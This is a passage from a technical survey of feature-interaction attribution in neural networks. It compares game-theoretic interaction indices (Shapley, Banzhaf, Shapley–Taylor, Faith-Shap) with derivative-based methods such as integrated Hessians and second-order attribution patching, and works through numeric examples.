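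The framework is more informative about conjunctions when it separates a head's queries from its keys. Chen, Plaat and van Stein examined a known circuit in GPT-2 small for sentences that introduce two people, such as Alice and Bob, and then repeat one name, as in "Bob gave a drink to". The correct completion is "Alice". Heads that suppress the repeated name were the strongest query-side input to the heads that copy the answer, but typically ranked only tenth on the key side. Heads that record the previous token appeared among the key-side inputs to induction heads in 98% of cases, with a median rank of third. These rankings excluded heads in the first layer, which received high credit even on prompts without a repeated name. The rankings are consistent with earlier causal experiments on which side each component feeds, but they don't identify which pairs of features match.

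## Interaction indices from cooperative game theory

An attention score splits exactly into terms for pairs of features because its formula is a product of two sums. Feature activations and logits have no such formula, so researchers have to infer the effect of each group of inputs from the outputs that different coalitions (subsets of the inputs) produce. Cooperative game theory, the source of Shapley values, also has measures for groups, called interaction indices.

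A game is a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition S, with 0 for the empty coalition. If a network's output at the baseline isn't 0, the researcher first subtracts it from every output. The feature with a threshold of 4 and edges of 3, 2 and 1.5 from A, B and C is a game. It outputs 5 for A and B, 4.5 for A and C, 6.5 for all three inputs, and 0 for every other coalition.

### Dividends

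The dividend of a group, m(S), is what remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller groups inside it. A single input's dividend is its output alone. The dividend of a pair is v(AB) − v(A) − v(B), which is the interaction effect I. For three inputs, the subtraction works out as

m(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

The single inputs return with a plus sign because subtracting all three pairs removes each of them once too often. The general formula alternates signs in the same way, a pattern called inclusion and exclusion:

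m(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(T)

In the example, the single inputs have dividends of 0, AB has 5, AC has 4.5, BC has 0, and ABC has 6.5 − 5 − 4.5 = −3.

Since each dividend is a remainder, the dividends inside a coalition must add up to its output:

v(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} m(T)

For all three inputs, this gives 5 + 4.5 − 3 = 6.5. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of a Set Function*, treat the dividends as another way of writing the game. The outputs and the dividends determine each other, so converting between them loses no information.

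The dividend of ABC is −3 because it corrects a double count. A's edge of 3 is part of the output for both AB and AC, so adding those two dividends counts it twice, but the full output contains it only once. The −3 does not indicate inhibition, since all three edges are positive.

Dividends also explain what Shapley values do. Consider a game that outputs m(T) when every member of T is present and 0 otherwise, which is a pure AND. Since Shapley values split the credit for an AND equally, each member gets m(T)/|T|. Any game is a sum of pure ANDs, one per dividend, and the Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values. Therefore

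φ_i = Σ_{T∋i} m(T)/|T|

In the example, A gets 5/2 + 4.5/2 − 3/3 = 3.75, B gets 5/2 − 1 = 1.5 and C gets 4.5/2 − 1 = 1.25. A feature that added three inputs worth 3.75, 1.5 and 1.25 would have the same Shapley values.

### Four ways to score a group

The dividend of a pair measures how two inputs interact when all the others are absent. Their interaction may be different in other contexts. Let Δ_S(T) be the interaction effect of the group S when the inputs in T are also present. For a pair, this is

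Δ_{ij}(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

The interaction between A and B is 5 without C and 6.5 − 4.5 = 2 with C. The interaction between B and C is 0 without A and 6.5 − 5 − 4.5 = −3 with A. An interaction index combines the numbers for each group into one score.

In *An Axiomatic Approach to the Concept of Interaction Among Players in Cooperative Games*, Grabisch and Roubens (1999) derived two such indices from axioms. According to *Axiomatic Characterizations of Probabilistic and Cardinal-Probabilistic Interaction Indices*, by Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, Guillermo Owen had already defined an index for pairs, which Murofushi and Soneda rediscovered twenty years later and Grabisch extended to larger groups. Grabisch and Roubens believed that game theorists had never considered interaction before.

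With n inputs in total, s inputs in S and t in T, the Shapley interaction index is

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T⊆N∖S} [t! (n − t − s)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S(T)

where N is the set of all inputs. It gives every possible size of T the same total weight. The Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens introduced, gives every coalition T the same weight instead:

I_B(S) = (1 / 2^{n−s}) · Σ_{T⊆N∖S} Δ_S(T)

Both indices satisfy three axioms. Under linearity, the index of a sum of games is the sum of their indices. Under symmetry, relabelling the inputs only relabels the scores. Under the dummy axiom, an input that always adds the same amount has no interaction with any other input. Many indices meet these conditions, so Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which relates each group's score to those of smaller groups. For a pair, the interaction of i and j must equal the value of i when j is always present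 minus the value of i when j is always absent. The values of single inputs then determine the scores of all larger groups. Shapley values lead to the Shapley interaction index, and Banzhaf values, which average an input's contribution over all coalitions equally, lead to the Banzhaf interaction index.

Neither index's scores sum to the output. The Shapley values of single inputs already do, so the scores for pairs are extra. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) shows that for a majority vote, whose output is always 0 or 1, the sum of the Shapley interaction indices over all groups alternates in sign and grows without limit in magnitude as voters are added.

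Their Shapley–Taylor index replaces the recursive axiom with two others. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output. Interaction distribution says that a pure AND gives no credit to groups smaller than both itself and a maximum size k, which the user chooses. Groups smaller than k therefore receive exactly their own dividends, and groups of size k also absorb the dividends of all larger groups:

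I_ST(S) = m(S) if s < k

I_ST(S) = (k/n) · Σ_{T⊆N∖S} Δ_S(T) / C(n − 1, t) if s = k

Here C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. When k = 1, the index is the Shapley value.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, object that interaction distribution favours the largest groups and ignores most of the game when scoring the smaller ones. Their index starts from prediction. It chooses scores E(T) for groups of up to ℓ inputs so that, for any coalition S, the scores of the groups inside S add up to roughly v(S). More precisely, it minimises

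Σ_S μ(S) · [v(S) − Σ_{T⊆S, |T|≤ℓ} E(T)]²

The weight of a coalition with s members is μ(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, s) · s · (n − s)], and the fit must be exact for the empty and full coalitions. These weights produce Shapley values when ℓ = 1. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index from a weighted fit of this kind that satisfies the linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency axioms.

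All four are easier to compare as rules for dividing dividends. This table gives the share of a dividend that goes to each single input and each pair inside a group of t inputs, for t of at least 2. The last two indices have a maximum size of 2:

| Index | Each single input | Each pair | Adds up to the output? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) | No |
| Banzhaf interaction | 1/2^(t−1) | 1/2^(t−2) | No |
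| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2/[t(t − 1)] | Yes |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2)/[t(t + 1)] | 6/[t(t + 1)] | Yes |

The Faith-Shap row follows from simplifying the general formula of Tsai and colleagues. In a group of three, each pair gets 6/12 = 1/2 of the dividend and each single input gets −2/12 = −1/6. The dividend of ABC is −3, so it adds −1.5 to each pair and 0.5 to each single input. The scores for the threshold-4 feature are:

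| Measure | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 | 0 | −3 | 6.5 |
| Shapley interaction | 3.75 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −3 | 8.5 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 4 | 1.75 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 | −3 | 9.25 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 | −1 | none | 6.5 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | −1.5 | none | 6.5 |

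Subtracting half the sum of an input's pair scores from its Shapley value also makes the Shapley interaction index add up at order 2. For A, this gives 3.75 − (3.5 + 3)/2 = 0.5, the same as Faith-Shap. The n-Shapley values, which *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes as a way to restore efficiency, extend this correction to larger groups.

### Why the indices disagree

Each index scores a pair as a weighted average of the same interaction effects, and only the weights differ. With three inputs, a pair has two contexts, one without the third input and one with it. The Shapley, Banzhaf and Faith-Shap pair scores give each context a weight of 1/2. Shapley–Taylor gives 2/3 to the context without the third input and 1/3 to the context with it. The interaction effect of A and B is 5 without the third input and 2 with it, so the first three indices give (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and Shapley–Taylor gives (2 × 5 + 2)/3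 = 4.

The Shapley–Taylor weights of 2/3 and 1/3 come from a different way of adding inputs in random order. In the Shapley interaction index, A and B join as one player, so C comes before them in half the orders. In Shapley–Taylor, all three join separately, and the context consists of the inputs that precede both A and B. It includes C only when C comes first, which happens in a third of the orders.

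With more inputs, the weights can change a score's sign. Tsai and colleagues describe a task for 11 people that produces nothing unless at least two take part. Otherwise, the output is 1 per participant minus 0.1 per pair for friction. The pair scores are 0.1 for Shapley–Taylor, 0 for the Shapley interaction index, −0.091 for Faith-Shap and −0.113 for the Banzhaf index.

The reason is that a pair's interaction effect is 1.9 when nobody else is present, −1.1 when one other person is, and −0.1 when two or more are. Shapley–Taylor gives the first context a weight of about 18%, the Shapley interaction index 10%, Faith-Shap 4.5% and the Banzhaf index 0.2%. Tsai and colleagues argue that the index should be close to −0.1, the friction between two people. This is sensible for predicting the output of a random team. But the task is also an AND at its lowest level, since nobody can start it alone,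 and an index close to −0.1 does not show this. Someone looking for conjunctions would want the 1.9 reported separately.

### Substitutes and complements

The pair B and C has a dividend of 0 but a negative score on all four indices. The dividend is 0 because B and C produce no output without A, whether separately or together. When A is present, either one is enough to push the feature over its threshold. Adding B to A alone raises the output from 0 to 5, while adding B to A and C raises it only from 4.5 to 6.5. B adds less in the second case because C has already pushed the feature over its threshold, so the two are substitutes.

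The interaction effect between the two is −3 because together they release A's contribution of 3 only once. Their own contributions of 2 and 1.5 still add up, so they don't affect the interaction. A and B, by contrast, are complements, since each makes the other more useful. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) gives the usual rule of thumb that a positive index indicates conjunctive behaviour, like a minimum, and a negative index indicates disjunctive behaviour, like a maximum.

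The rule assumes that the inputs raise the output. In a model of house prices, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that most of the influential pairs were substitutes, probably because the inputs were correlated. When the inputs lowered the predicted price, substitutes had positive interaction scores, because together they lowered it by less than the sum of their separate reductions. A negative score can also mean that one input blocks another. C does not block B here, because adding C to A and B raises the output from 5 to 6.5, whereas blocking would lower it.

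Interactions can also reverse the direction of the single effects. Tsai and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT, an early language model from Google, on short film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their pair score was 0.818 in favour of a positive review. A reader who saw only the single-word scores from the same fit would think that both words counted against the film.

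### When stopping at pairs misleads

With many inputs, researchers usually score only single inputs and pairs. How much this loses depends on the dividends of larger groups. For the threshold-4 feature, the loss is modest. The next table adds up the scores inside each coalition and compares the totals with the actual output:

| Inputs present | Actual output | Shapley values only | Shapley–Taylor | Faith-Shap |
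|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, C | 0 | 2.75 | −1 | −0.5 |
| A, C | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 4 |
| A, B | 5 | 5.25 | 4 | 4.5 |
| A, B, C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |

Faith-Shap's error never exceeds 0.5, whereas the Shapley values alone predict 3.75 in a case where the feature is inactive. The pair scores also reflect the rule A AND (B OR C) fairly well, since AB and AC are strongly positive and BC is negative.

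At a threshold of 6, the same edges form a three-way AND. The only nonzero dividend is 6.5, for ABC. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 3.25, Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 2.17, and Faith-Shap gives each pair 3.25 and each single input −1.08. Any two inputs have no effect without the third, but a reader would conclude from these scores that they have a sizeable effect together. Faith-Shap's negative single-input scores only correct for the inflated pair scores, since no input ever lowers the output.

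Dhamdhere and colleagues use a similar case against the Shapley interaction index. Their function adds 1 for each of three inputs present, plus c when all three are. They expect scores of 1 for each input and c/3 for each pair, as Shapley–Taylor gives, but the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2. If the single-input scores are then adjusted so that all the scores sum to the output, each input gets 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is above 6. (They print 1 − c/3, but the scores would then not sum to the output.) The later Faith-Shap index also gives each input 1 − c/6, so their objection applies to it too.

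The opposite error occurs with a 2-of-3 vote, in which each pair has a dividend of 1 and the triple has −2. The Shapley interaction index is 0 for every pair, as Dhamdhere and colleagues point out. Order-2 Faith-Shap also gives 0 for every pair and 1/3 for each single input, the same values it would give for the average of the three inputs. Shapley–Taylor gives 1/3 to each pair and 0 to each input, which at least shows that no input has an effect on its own.

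Truncating the dividends themselves is riskier, because then even the total can be wrong. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) scores attention heads to remove the least important ones. Its game is based on the entropy of the positions that heads attend to most, measured on 500 mathematical word problems. A head's score is its own dividend plus half of each pair dividend, and the dividends of larger groups are omitted. Applied to the threshold-4 feature, this formula would give A 4.75, B 2.5 and C 2.25, which add up to 9.5 when the output is 6.5. The scores might still rank heads usefully, but the omitted dividends can be as large as the included ones.

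Checking how well the scores predict the model's output across coalitions is a partial safeguard. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) measures faithfulness as the share of the variation in a model's output across random coalitions that an explanation predicts. Order-2 Faith-Shap has a faithfulness of 0.97 on the threshold-4 feature. But it also reaches 0.81 on the three-way AND, where its pair scores are misleading, so fairly high faithfulness does not guarantee that the pair scores are right. Checking the coalitions in which a claimed pair appears without other inputs is a more direct test.

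### The cost of all coalitions

Computing any of these indices exactly generally requires v(S) for all 2^n coalitions, which is about a million for 20 inputs and about a trillion for 40. Each coalition takes only an addition and a comparison for a feature in a transcoder graph, so 20 direct inputs are feasible, but a logit requires a run of the model for each coalition. Kang and colleagues put the practical limit of earlier interaction indices at about 20 inputs.

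Sampling reduces the computation needed, but higher-order interactions still require a lot. Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, show that for one common estimator of the Shapley interaction index, the variance bound grows in proportion to n for pairs and n² for triples. Faith-Shap is easier to estimate because it is a regression. On reviews of 15 words, Tsai and colleagues needed 887 model runs to estimate Faith-Shap's pair scores to a set accuracy, compared with 2,781 for Shapley–Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

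Dhamdhere and colleagues used a simpler shortcut for long texts. They selected the most influential words with integrated gradients and computed interactions only among those. This can miss conjunctions, because each input to a large AND gets little first-order credit and may not be selected.

### The baseline and the starting point

So far, an absent input has contributed 0. Suppose the baseline for A is instead half of its current activation, so that A still contributes 1.5 when "absent". B and C then reach 5 without A and activate the feature. Their dividend rises from 0 to 5, and their Shapley interaction index changes from −1.5 to 1, which means that changing A's baseline has turned B and C from substitutes into complements.

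Dividends also depend on whether the researcher starts from nothing and adds inputs or starts from the full set and removes them. If the value of a group is the output lost by removing it, A alone has a dividend of 6.5, B has 2 and C has 1.5, while AB has −2, AC has −1.5, BC has 3 and ABC has −3. These also sum to 6.5. The first set of dividends shows which groups are sufficient to produce output, and the second shows that A is necessary by itself. The dividend of BC is positive here because removing both inputs loses all 6.5 of the output, while the separate losses add up to only 3.5. Shapley values are the same in either direction, and the Shapley interaction index of a pair only changes sign, so neither shows the difference between sufficiency and necessity.

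A further choice is how to fill in the absent inputs. Sarpong and Commey contrast replacing them with reference values and averaging over their distribution given the present inputs. The two approaches agree in general only if the inputs are independent. Suppose a network outputs a and ignores b, but a and b are always equal in the data and each is on half the time. When both are on, replacing absent inputs with 0 gives a dividend of 1 to a and 0 to both b and the pair. With averaging, knowing b also determines a, so the expected output is 0.5 with neither input known and 1 with either or both. After subtracting the starting 0.5, each input has a dividend of 0.5 and the pair has −0.5. This negative interaction comes from redundancy in the data, since the network never uses b. Replacement is the better choice for questions about mechanism.

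### Coalitions that never occur

Replacement also has a drawback, because it creates combinations the model never encounters. For example, applying the interaction formula to the addition feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 requires the output when the second number has no last digit, which never happens in an ordinary sum. The model's response to such an input may be an accident of training that has no role in its normal behaviour.

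This objection is weaker for one transcoder feature than for a whole model, since the feature's response to any coalition of direct inputs can be calculated exactly. But that response may still be irrelevant if the coalition includes an input without another that always accompanies it. The objection is much stronger for logits, because an unusual combination passes through many later layers before affecting them. However, only artificial coalitions can separate the effects of inputs that always occur together.

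The indices make the problem worse by fixing each context's weight regardless of how often the context occurs. The framework of Fujimoto and colleagues is more flexible. It allows any average of interaction effects whose weights form a probability distribution over contexts, so a researcher could weight contexts by their observed frequencies. If A is active in 90% of the cases where B and C are, the score for B and C would be 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7 instead of −1.5. This would describe ordinary behaviour better, but the score would depend on the choice of texts.

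### Whether one index is correct

Tsai and colleagues regard linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency as natural axioms, and the recursive and interaction distribution axioms as less natural. The criticism is fair, but Faith-Shap is itself unique only if we also assume that the best scores minimise a weighted squared error. Shapley–Taylor satisfies the same four axioms but does not minimise that error. Faith-Shap is the better choice for accurate predictions across coalitions, and Shapley–Taylor for keeping larger interactions out of smaller groups' scores.

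Sarpong and Commey say that asking which attribution method is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That seems right for interaction indices too, but an index can still answer a specific question poorly. For example, a pair score of 0 for a 2-of-3 vote is a poor answer to whether the vote needs more than one input.

Much of the disagreement also disappears when the list is not truncated. Grabisch and colleagues give formulas for converting the complete set of Shapley or Banzhaf interaction indices into dividends, or back into the game itself, so all of these contain the same information. For a feature with three or four important inputs, a researcher can print the dividends or the outputs used to compute them. The choice of index matters when there are too many groups to list. Faith-Shap is then better for predicting the effects of many random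 ablations, and Shapley–Taylor for checking whether inputs have any effect alone.

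## Second derivatives, Taylor terms and integrated Hessians

Computing interaction indices usually takes many runs of the model because they require the output for many coalitions. Derivatives can estimate interactions with less compute because they measure how the output changes around a single point. First-order scores such as gradient times input use first derivatives, which are the slopes of the output in each input. Second derivatives measure how each slope changes, including how the slope in one input depends on the value of another.

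### The cross term

Let g_i be the slope of the output f in input i, and let H_ij be the rate at which that slope changes as input j increases. The table of all the H_ij is the Hessian. If the inputs change by δ₁, …, δ_n, the second-order Taylor expansion is

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_i H_ii δ_i² + Σ_{i<j} δ_i H_ij δ_j

Removing input i with a zero baseline means setting δ_i = −x_i, and δ is 0 for every input that stays. The terms in δ_i and δ_i² predict the effect of removing one input. The cross term δ_i H_ij δ_j is nonzero only when both inputs change, so it estimates their interaction effect I.

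The product xy at (1, 1) has an output of 1, slopes of 1 in both inputs and H_xy = 1. If both inputs are set to zero, the first-order prediction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The cross term adds (−1)(1)(−1) = 1, which gives the correct answer of 0. The cross term is also exact for an attention score, which is linear in the query and in the key.

Conjunctions of more inputs need higher-order Taylor terms. For xyz at (1, 1, 1), the first-order prediction for removing all three inputs is −2. The three second-order cross terms raise it to 1, and the third-order term of −1 brings it to the correct value of 0.

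### Thresholds have no curvature

The function ReLU(a + b − 1) also has an output of 1 and slopes of 1 at (1, 1). The first-order predictions for removing a or b alone are both 0, which is correct. The prediction for removing both is −1 instead of 0, as it was for the product. This time the cross term does not correct the error, because the function is exactly linear around (1, 1) and its second and higher derivatives there are all zero.

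For a smooth function, the interaction I equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the rectangle between the baseline and the input. The ReLU's curvature all lies on the line a + b = 1, where the slope jumps from 0 to 1, so a second derivative taken at any other point is zero.

JumpReLU is worse because the output itself jumps at the threshold. The invented "say Austin" feature has a preactivation of 3.0, of which "Texas" supplies 2.0 and "capital" 1.2, with −0.2 from other sources. With a threshold of 2.0, the Taylor predictions are wrong even for single removals:

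| Removed | Predicted activation | Actual activation |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 1.0 | 0 |
| "Capital" | 1.8 | 0 |
| Both | −0.2 | 0 |

Averaging slopes along a path misses the jump. As the two inputs go from absent to present, the preactivation rises from −0.2 to 3.0, but the activation has a slope of 1 only between 2.0 and 3.0. Integrated gradients would therefore account for 1.0 of the activation and miss the other 2.0, which would violate completeness.

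In an attribution graph's local replacement model, the features' thresholds are the only nonlinearity left, so the Hessian of any logit with respect to the features is zero almost everywhere. A method that used only this Hessian would detect no interactions on any prompt, even if the graph contained many AND gates. Calculating the gates from the edges and thresholds is much better. Second derivatives are more useful in the original model, where attention is smooth and the neurons often are too.

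### Smoothing and finite differences

One remedy is to round off the kink. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, replace each ReLU in a trained network with the softplus function

softplus_β(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx))

which approaches ReLU as β increases. The network needs no retraining. However, smoothing is not enough to rescue the cross term at a single point, as the softplus version of the AND shows:

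| β | True I of the smoothed function | Cross term at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.0005 |

With a small β, the cross term is a fair estimate of the interaction, but the smoothed function no longer behaves much like an AND. Raising β brings the function close to the original, but the curvature at (1, 1) almost vanishes. Using a large β and adding up second derivatives along a path that crosses the bend avoids both problems. Sharper bends need more points on the path. For a one-layer softplus network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of points that grows with β².

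Janizek and colleagues do not cover JumpReLU, where smoothing can give the local cross term the wrong sign. One way to smooth it is to multiply the preactivation h by an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−β(h − θ))), which rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold θ. For "say Austin" with θ = 2.0 and β = 2, the smoothed function has an interaction effect of 1.8, but the cross term at the current inputs is −1.3. The cross term is negative because the curve levels off above the threshold and the slope is already falling there, so a local second derivative would misclassify this AND as an OR.

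Finite differences avoid derivatives. The formula for I is a finite difference and works for any function, but using it to test one input against every other takes many runs.

A compromise is to compute first-order scores for all inputs, remove one input, and compute the scores again. Janizek and colleagues describe an earlier method of this type, Deep Feature Interaction Maps, developed for DNA sequences. It detects interactions that a local Hessian misses, but when a feature has a threshold, the result can depend on which input is removed. If "say Austin" has a threshold of 1.5, removing "Texas" turns the feature off and lowers the score of "capital" from 1.2 to 0, a change equal to the true interaction effect. Removing "capital" instead leaves the feature active, so the score of "Texas" stays at 2.0 and the method finds no interaction.

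### Integrated Hessians

The integrated gradients score of input i from a baseline x′, written φ_i(x), is itself a function of x, so Janizek and colleagues apply integrated gradients to it again. They define Γ_ij as the score that input j receives when the function being explained is φ_i. In other words, Γ_ij measures how much of input i's importance is due to input j. For two different inputs,

Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

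Here α and β are positions along the inner and outer lines, and β is unrelated to the smoothing parameter. The factor α comes from differentiating φ_i with respect to x_j, because the inner integral evaluates f at x′ + α(x − x′), which moves by α when x_j moves by 1. The factor β appears because the outer integral evaluates φ_i partway along the line, where input i is β(x_i − x′_i) from its baseline.

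When i = j, the product rule adds a first-order term:

Γ_ii = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ + (x_i − x′_i)² ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂x_i² (x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

The scores inherit several axioms from integrated gradients. Under interaction completeness, the Γ_ij sum to f(x) − f(x′). Under self-completeness, an input that interacts with nothing has Γ_ii = φ_i. An input at its baseline has no interactions. The scores are also linear and symmetric, and two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. For smooth functions Γ_ij = Γ_ji, so the total interaction between two distinct inputs i and j is 2Γ_ij.

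For xy at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the slope in x at the point (αβ, αβ) is αβ, which averages 1/4. The mixed second derivative is 1, so its average with the weight αβ is also 1/4. Each input therefore gets 1/4 alone, and the pair gets 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This table gives the scores for four functions at (1, 1), using the limit of ever sharper smoothing for the two with kinks:

| Function | Each input alone | Pair |
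|---|---|---|
| xy | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| AND: ReLU(a + b − 1) | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Average: (a + b)/2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| OR: min(1, a + b) | 0.67 | −0.35 |

Unlike integrated gradients, integrated Hessians distinguish the AND, the average and the OR, and the pair scores have the right signs.

Janizek and colleagues make the same point with a network that computes XOR. Integrated gradients give identical scores when both inputs are on and when both are off, while integrated Hessians show a negative interaction only when both are on. The Hessian at the input itself would show no interaction, because the network's output is flat around all four input combinations.

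They also tested the method on simulated data whose labels were sums of interactions between pairs of inputs. On one task, it identified the largest interactions faster than every competitor except a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index. That version scales badly, and they estimated it would need about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 samples with 500 inputs each.

In a small language model trained to classify film reviews, "painfully" and "funny" had a strong positive interaction, although "painfully" had a negative score. Several negative adjectives describing the same film also interacted positively because each additional one lowered the rating by less, so their positive interaction reflects redundancy rather than an AND.

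### How much credit the pair should get

Shapley–Taylor, the index that keeps larger interactions out of smaller groups' scores, gives the whole output of xy to the pair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) defend this allocation in *Distributing Synergy Functions*. They call a function a pure interaction of a group if it depends on exactly the inputs in the group and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline. With a zero baseline, xy meets this definition, so they argue that a method for scoring pairs should give x and y nothing individually.

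They prove that every function splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. The values of these parts are the dividends, now defined for continuous as well as binary inputs.

Integrated Hessians divide the credit according to the inputs' exponents, which can be very misleading. For x¹⁰⁰y at (1, 1), the formula that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn derive assigns 98% of the output to x alone, 2% to the pair and 0.01% to y alone, even though x has no effect without y.

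For xy, Shapley–Taylor describes the mechanism better than Γ_xx does, since an experimenter who starts from the baseline input and restores only x will see no change. One could defend Γ_xx as an account of where x's credit comes from, rather than as the effect of x alone. Integrated gradients give x a score of xy/2, which is itself a product, so half of it is due to x and half to y. That account is coherent, and the exponents contain information about sensitivity that dividends ignore. But Janizek and colleagues call Γ_xx the "main effect" of x after subtracting its interactions, which would lead most readers to expect an effect without y.

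Lundstrom and Razaviyayn suggest a simple fix, an augmented version that first assigns each single input and each pair its own dividend, then uses integrated Hessians only to divide what remains. They still doubt that any one method is best for every purpose.

Butler and colleagues extend integrated Hessians to larger groups of inputs. They treat attribution to input i as an operator A_i that turns one function into another. Integrated gradients are A_i f, integrated Hessians are A_i A_j f, and third-order scores are A_i A_j A_k f. The operators are linear and can be applied in any order. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores one order lower, so a second-order explanation always agrees with the first-order one.

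They tested this on 500 noisy samples from

3x₁x₂x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₅x₆ + x₆x₇x₈

A model fitted to these samples gave second- and third-order scores with the expected interaction structure, though that structure includes credit for smaller groups. At third order with a zero baseline, the triple in x₁x₂x₃ gets only 2/9 of the output. Each of the three pairs also gets 2/9, and each input gets 1/27, although no pair has any effect without the third input. The scores also depend on the order the researcher chooses. The pair in xy gets 1/2 of the credit at second order and 3/4 at third order. Applying the operators more times moves the credit towards the dividends, which can be computed directly from the coalitions.

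### Hessian-vector products

A Hessian for n inputs has n² entries, far too many to compute when n is large. A Hessian-vector product gives the result of multiplying the Hessian by a chosen vector v without computing the Hessian itself. The procedure has two steps:

1. Compute the slopes g with an ordinary backward pass, keeping the record of how the program calculated them.
2. Take the dot product g · v, which is a single number, and run a second backward pass to find its slopes. These slopes are Hv.

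Suppose v contains δ_i for input i and zeros elsewhere. Entry j of Hv is then H_ji δ_i, and multiplying it by δ_j gives the cross term of i and j. One Hessian-vector product therefore gives the cross terms between input i and every other input, and covering all pairs among n inputs takes n products. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that a product took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as an ordinary gradient-based estimate on three small language models.

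Putting every input's change into v at once takes less compute, but it gives only the sum of each input's own curvature and its cross terms, and the cross terms can cancel each other. In xy − xz at (1, 1, 1), for example, x has a cross term of 1 with y and −1 with z, which sum to 0.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses random vectors of 1s and −1s to estimate each component's own curvature. The cross terms average out over many random vectors but make individual estimates noisy. For a single vector, the variance of the estimate for component i is the sum of H_ij² over all other components j, where H is the Hessian measured per unit of each component's change. Zhang and colleagues treat this variance as a nuisance, but it could also be used to find, with little computation, components that interact strongly with something, though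 it would not identify what they interact with.

### Second-order attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates the effect of activation patching from gradients, so one backward pass gives estimates for every component. Zhang and Wang add the second-order Taylor term for each component separately. For a component that outputs a vector, such as an attention head, this term is ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the output and H is the Hessian with respect to it.

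In tests on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, the correction typically reduced the relative error by 72% to 90% for attention heads and by 56% to 67% for MLP neurons before the activation function. After the activation function, where the errors were already small, it reduced them by only 2% to 7%.

Most of the important curvature came from later layers. In MLP neurons, curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the neuron's own curvature made the estimates much worse.

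The second-order correction improved the estimate for a head in GPT-2 small that detects repeated names in the task with sentences such as the one about Alice and Bob. The head's true effect was 0.77, which ranked it 7th among the heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.17 and ranked it 27th. The second-order estimate was 0.40, which raised it to 12th.

The correction can also overshoot when the patch is large. On the same task in Pythia-410M, it raised the error for the five most important heads from 22% to 47%. Dividing the patch into five steps and taking new derivatives at each one lowered the error to 18%. In theory, the remaining error falls with the square of the number of steps if the function is smooth enough. Small steps also help with a ReLU, since the later steps start on its flat side, but they would still miss the jump in a JumpReLU.

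Errors remained large on prompts about facts. In Gemma-2-2B, the error for the top five heads was 52% with attribution patching, 43% with one correction and 41% with five steps. Integrated gradients should become exact as the number of steps grows, but with ten steps its error was also 41%. The output may change too abruptly along the path for ten points to capture, though the error could have another source.

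Zhang and Wang also patched individual SAE features in GPT-2 small. Their correction reduced the mean error by 81% at layer 5 and 85% at layer 9, but the uncorrected estimates already correlated with the true effects at 0.9996 or higher. Single-feature estimates can be this accurate even when features interact strongly. For both xy and ReLU(a + b − 1) at (1, 1), first-order estimates are exact for each single removal and wrong only for the joint one. The test also measured effects through the original model, so it did not involve later features' thresholds.

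None of these experiments measured the interaction between a chosen pair of components. Zhang and Wang note that patching several components together adds cross terms δ_iᵀH_ijδ_j, and say that measuring them for n components would take on the order of n² Hessian-vector products. But n products should be enough, since each one gives a component's cross terms with all the others.

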